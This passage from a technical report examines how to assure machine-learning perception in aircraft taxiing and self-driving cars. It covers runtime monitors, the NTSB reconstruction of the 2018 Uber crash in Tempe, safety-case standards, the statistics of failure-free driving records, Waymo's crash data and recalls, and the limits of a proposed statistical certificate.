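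But without GPS, the system has only the vision and inertial monitors. Snow that hides the centreline from the network also hides it from the vision monitor's conventional image processing. In the earlier example, the error in the inertial monitor's estimate exceeds 1 metre after 14 seconds. The aircraft would then have to stop, even if the network was performing well.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that complex computer vision has no straightforward alternative to deep networks that could serve as an independent check, as GPS can for taxiing. The paper studies runway detection during landing and groups monitors by what they detect: conditions outside the operational design domain, inputs unlike the training data, and signs that the particular model is about to fail. It reports that unfamiliar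 input is at best a rough proxy for error. A network can handle an unusual image and fail on an ordinary one. Cofer's confidence monitor relies on this proxy, but only to help decide when the network may resume.

Runway geometry can provide a partial check on a network's estimates. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method that GPS receivers use to detect a faulty satellite. The landing system estimates the positions of several runway features and the uncertainty of each, then flags estimates that are inconsistent with the known runway geometry. This would catch one misplaced corner, but it might not catch a network that mistook a parallel runway of the same size for the right one, because the errors would be consistent with each other.

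### False alarms and tasks without a safe stop

Halting is safe for the aircraft in most taxiing situations, but it blocks the runway, where another aircraft may be about to land. Slides from the Software Certification Consortium (2023) therefore list "do not stop too often" as a goal for TaxiNet, alongside staying on the runway.

Even a very low false-alarm rate per check can cause too many unnecessary stops. A monitor that checks the aircraft ten times a second makes 9,000 checks in a 15-minute taxi. If each check has an independent one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, about 8.6% of taxis will include an unnecessary stop. Reducing this to one taxi in a thousand requires a rate of about one false alarm in nine million checks. The designer can raise the threshold to get fewer alarms, but this leaves the backup less of the distance it needs. Repeated switching between the network and the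 backup is also a problem, which ASTM advises designers to prevent.

An aircraft in the air has no equivalent of HALT. Cofer's slides list the later challenges as avoiding collisions, deciding whether to land or go around, and deciding whether to reject a take-off. An aircraft can reject a take-off only while it has enough runway left to stop. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a collision-avoidance system with a conventional backup planner. Software predicts the paths of both aircraft under the network's plan and under the backup's, then selects a plan. The tests again included a deliberately defective network. The backup must itself be able to avoid a collision, so its designers face much of the original task.

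### Whether the monitor is easier to verify

Defenders of run-time assurance reply that the parts around the network are still far easier to verify than the network. Nobody can trace TaxiNet's weights to requirements, but the contingency manager chooses among three commands using rules that people wrote, and Cofer's team could generate it with a proof. ASTM also intends the approach to let a manufacturer replace the unproved component after certification with few changes to what the regulator approved, whereas a proof about a network's weights would have to be repeated whenever someone retrained it.

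The reply is convincing for the switch and for a backup that applies the brakes, but weaker for the monitor. In 2020 Cofer asked whether engineers could build monitors and backups that were simpler to verify than the network. That depends on the task. Comparing a GPS position with a line in a database is simple, but confirming what is in a camera image may require another network. In 2023 Cofer still ranked vision among the hardest functions to assure, and listed run-time assurance as one tool alongside formal methods and dense testing.

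The proposal has since spread to much larger models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for drones and other machines that use large pretrained models to help them perceive, reason and plan. It keeps Sha's condition that the backup be simple and verified. That condition is more valuable with a large model, because it is harder to prove things about the model. But engineers with a large model are also more likely to attempt tasks for which nobody knows a simple backup.

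## Self-driving cars: driving records and safety cases in place of component proofs

City driving has no simple backup, because a car that stops suddenly in traffic can cause a crash. When Uber tested self-driving cars on public roads, its backup was a person in the driver's seat. On 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Since then, the industry has relied mainly on driving records and safety arguments about the whole vehicle, and has made little use of proofs about learned components.

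### Tempe, 2018

The car, a Volvo running Uber's own driving software, was travelling at about 45 miles per hour, or 20 metres per second. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's decisions from recorded data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

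The software labelled every object and used the label to predict where the object would go. For example, it generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It made no such prediction for an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
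| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software also used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but it discarded them whenever the label changed. Suppose someone is walking at 1.4 metres per second towards a lane 4 metres away. Two sightings half a second apart are enough to calculate the walking speed and predict that the person will reach the lane in just under 3 seconds. If the label changes between the sightings, the software has only one position and cannot calculate a speed. In Tempe, the label kept changing, so the software repeatedly discarded the woman's earlier positions.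 When a label did last for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back from braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if a deceleration of at most 7 metres per second squared could still prevent the collision. That was not enough, so the car sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown, and it hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

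When the delay began, the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of 19.3²/(2 × 22), or about 8.5 metres per second squared. Police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. Immediate full braking might have stopped it just in time, and would at least have made the impact much slower.

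The car had also detected the woman early enough to stop within its software's braking limits. The software limited both how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 2.1 seconds at its speed before braking. With the one-second delay, it needed 3.1 seconds of warning.

A bound on the classifier's error rate would not have revealed this problem, because it does not measure how often the label changes. If a classifier mislabels 10 of 100 frames, the label changes twice when the errors are consecutive but 20 times when they are isolated, and the software discards the object's history at each change. A test could count the label changes, but they were dangerous only because of how the tracking software responded to them. The braking delay was outside the classifier. Engineers could have exposed both faults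 by running the complete system on simulated crossings away from crosswalks.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators. Whenever Uber's system was driving, it switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

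### Safety cases and the standards behind them

Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure on that trip. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronic systems in cars, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, so it does not readily apply to a crash in which no failure was reported. The standard, whose second edition appeared in 2018, has assurance levels from A to D, with D the strictest, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. For software, it requires traceable requirements, tests with structural coverage, and upper estimates of running time and memory. These rules are useful for the code that runs a network, but as in aviation, testing every branch of that code reveals little about the network's weights.

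A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as low sun dazzling a camera. The Tempe crash fits this description better. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes the two standards as insufficient for cars that do all of the driving, even if only under some conditions.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive requirements for the learned component from the vehicle's hazards, justify their choice of data, test the component and monitor it in use. The document also covers confidence in training frameworks and other software tools, which can introduce errors when converting a model. It lets developers decide what error rate is acceptable and how to show that the component meets it. A PAS, or "publicly available specification",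 is a provisional document that ISO must later renew, turn into a full standard or withdraw.

UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, is built around the *safety case*. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), required such a case to contain essentially everything relevant to safety and gave developers long lists of prompts. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is still listed as the most recent and assumes that nobody is supervising the vehicle. UL says the standard also addresses the reliability of the hardware and software that machine learning needs.

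A safety case for the Tempe tests might have included these claims:

| Claim | Evidence an assessor could demand |
|---|---|
| The sensors detect a person in time | Detection distances at night |
| The software predicts where the person is going | Simulated crossings, including some away from crosswalks |
| The car brakes in time | Worst-case execution time, and every deliberate delay |
| The operator takes over if the software fails | Records of where operators look |

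Uber had little basis for the last claim, and an assessor who examined the third would have found the one-second delay. A safety case can include proved bounds and tests on the final hardware as evidence, but the developer chooses which claims to make and how to support them. If nobody at Uber had thought of people crossing away from a crosswalk, a well-written safety case could also have left them out. The prompt lists reduce this risk, but only for hazards their writers thought of.

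### What a failure-free record proves

Developers can also let the car drive and count its failures. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−λn). The largest rate that would still give a failure-free record at least 5% of the time satisfies

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n hours without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. The same reasoning gave an upper bound of about one in 1,430 on the fraction of inputs that cause excessive drift in the helicopter weight estimator.

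By the NTSB's figures, Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. The company's records, which began in September 2016, included 37 earlier crashes and incidents, none of which involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. Even if the cars had driven themselves on every trip, this record would have shown only that they hit a pedestrian less than once in about 16,700 trips, or 187,000 miles.

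Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is one per billion hours of operation. Showing this by testing would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would still need about 340 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA argued from this arithmetic that nobody can measure such reliability by testing. They also rejected two alternatives. The first, reliability-growth models, extrapolates from failures found during debugging, but when failures are this rare, collecting enough of them takes far too long. The second is to run several independently written versions and compare their answers. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of one version's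 failures also affect the other, they fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Ruling out that rate of shared failures would take 30 million hours of testing, or about 3,400 years.

Road safety has a less demanding benchmark than aviation. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) uses the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars match this rate takes about 275 million miles without a death. At an average of 30 miles per hour, human drivers have one death in about 3 million hours, roughly 300 times aviation's target rate. A large taxi fleet can drive enough miles to test against the human rate, but no fleet could operate long enough to confirm the aviation figure.

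The figure of 275 million miles applies only if the cars are involved in no deaths. Cars that were 20% safer than human drivers would still be involved in some. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would be involved in about 54 deaths and the safer cars in about 44, a difference only just larger than chance could explain.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has by far the most detailed public record. The latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers, based on police-reported crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction it found was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier study, covering 7.1 million miles, found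 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries.

Waymo now applies the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The expected numbers below are for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Expected | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
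| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference in serious crashes. With three crashes observed, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is 7.8, which is 87% below the human figure. Any serious doubt is about whether the comparison is fair. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers and older cars, and many minor crashes are never reported to police. Waymo corrects the injury figures for under-reporting with a national estimate, which may not fit each city.

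Studies of other data have found similar results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models, so older cars explain little of the gap. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes over about 50 million miles, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but they cover a later period and a different kind of crash.

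These records provide strong evidence about injuries on the city streets where Waymo operates, but they do not settle whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Even without a death, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million required, and a single death, whoever was at fault, would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Since the national rate includes freeways and country roads, a fair benchmark for city streets would require a different distance.

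Waymo responds to people who would rather wait by citing another RAND study, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That is a good reason not to demand a perfect car, but someone first has to know that the car is slightly safer, and confirming a 20% lower death rate takes 5 billion miles of driving.

### New software and an old record

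Waymo's total combines miles from many software releases. The company says that separating them by release would weaken the statistics, and that it uses its safety case to judge each release before use. The crash record then serves as a check on that process.

A software update can introduce a fault, as a Waymo recall in December 2025 shows. Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The software had long included a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, it sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus and made it drive on.

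The old feature had not caused this behaviour with the old predictions, just as the inertial software that destroyed Ariane 5 had worked on Ariane 4. A test of the new prediction method alone could have shown an improvement and still missed the fault. The release went into wide use in mid-September, and Waymo began replacing it on 5 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, so the fault would not have appeared in the crash record.

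Most of the reported violations came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). One of them had a different immediate cause (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix was adequate. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

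The time a release needs to build its own driving record depends on which outcome is measured. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove roughly 4 million miles a week. Human drivers in its cities have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a release needs about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show a lower rate, which takes about four weeks. The 275 million miles needed for deaths would take about 16 months. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about seven weeks when Waymo began replacing it.

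A driving record also applies only to the conditions in which the cars earned it. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where the company has driven relatively little. In July 2026 Waymo filed a recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), over cars driving at speed in freeway construction zones. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Waymo cars still had 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of them collisions. California banned the company from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It later recalled all 4,488 vehicles, and issued a second recall the same day because cars had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. These events don't contradict the 95% reduction in serious crashes on city streets, but that figure did not show how the cars would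 behave in a closed freeway lane.

### A statistical certificate before release

Testing by sampling could avoid the wait for road miles. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate in two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate, such as glare or a scratched lens. Then the developer samples the network's behaviour to show that its failure probability is no higher than δ:

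1. Choose random images that the network labels correctly.
2. Make many randomly disturbed copies of each image and record the network's highest confidence in any wrong label.
3. Check that these confidence values follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve, if necessary after rescaling them.
4. Calculate from the curve how often a disturbance would push a wrong label past a chosen threshold.
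5. Average the results over the images and add a margin for sampling error, using Hoeffding's inequality.

The method needs no access to the weights, so a developer could apply it to the deployed model on its final hardware, and the results would include the effects of rounding and compilation. Levy and Perl require a new certificate after every material update, and the developer can produce one by repeating the sampling.

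Levy and Perl give the example of an emergency braking system with δ set at one failure per billion hours, but they report no measurements. With a target this low, the result depends critically on the assumption that confidences follow a normal curve. Suppose the highest wrong confidence across disturbed copies of an image averages 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 is then six standard deviations above the average, and the curve gives a probability of about one in a billion of exceeding it. A thousand disturbed copies would rarely include one beyond three or four standard deviations, so they cannot show whether the curve still holds at six. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and lead to an unsafe system being certified.

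They cite a comparison on small collision-avoidance networks, where the estimates differed from exact counts by less than 1%. If that means one percentage point, the error could have been almost ten million times the target.

Keeping the sampling error within one in a billion at 99% confidence requires about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ images, according to Hoeffding's inequality. At a million images a second, that would take about 84,000 years, not counting the disturbed copies. The units also differ, since the method estimates a probability per disturbed image and the target is a rate per hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour. The method is more plausible for modest targets, such as one failure in a thousand images, where the same inequality requires about 2.6 million images.

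The first step selects only images that the network already gets right, which leaves out the most obvious failures. The procedure then measures only whether disturbances make those correct answers wrong, so a network that missed one pedestrian in 20 could still receive a good score on the other 19. Uber's software never labelled the woman in Tempe as a pedestrian, so images of her would not have entered the sample.
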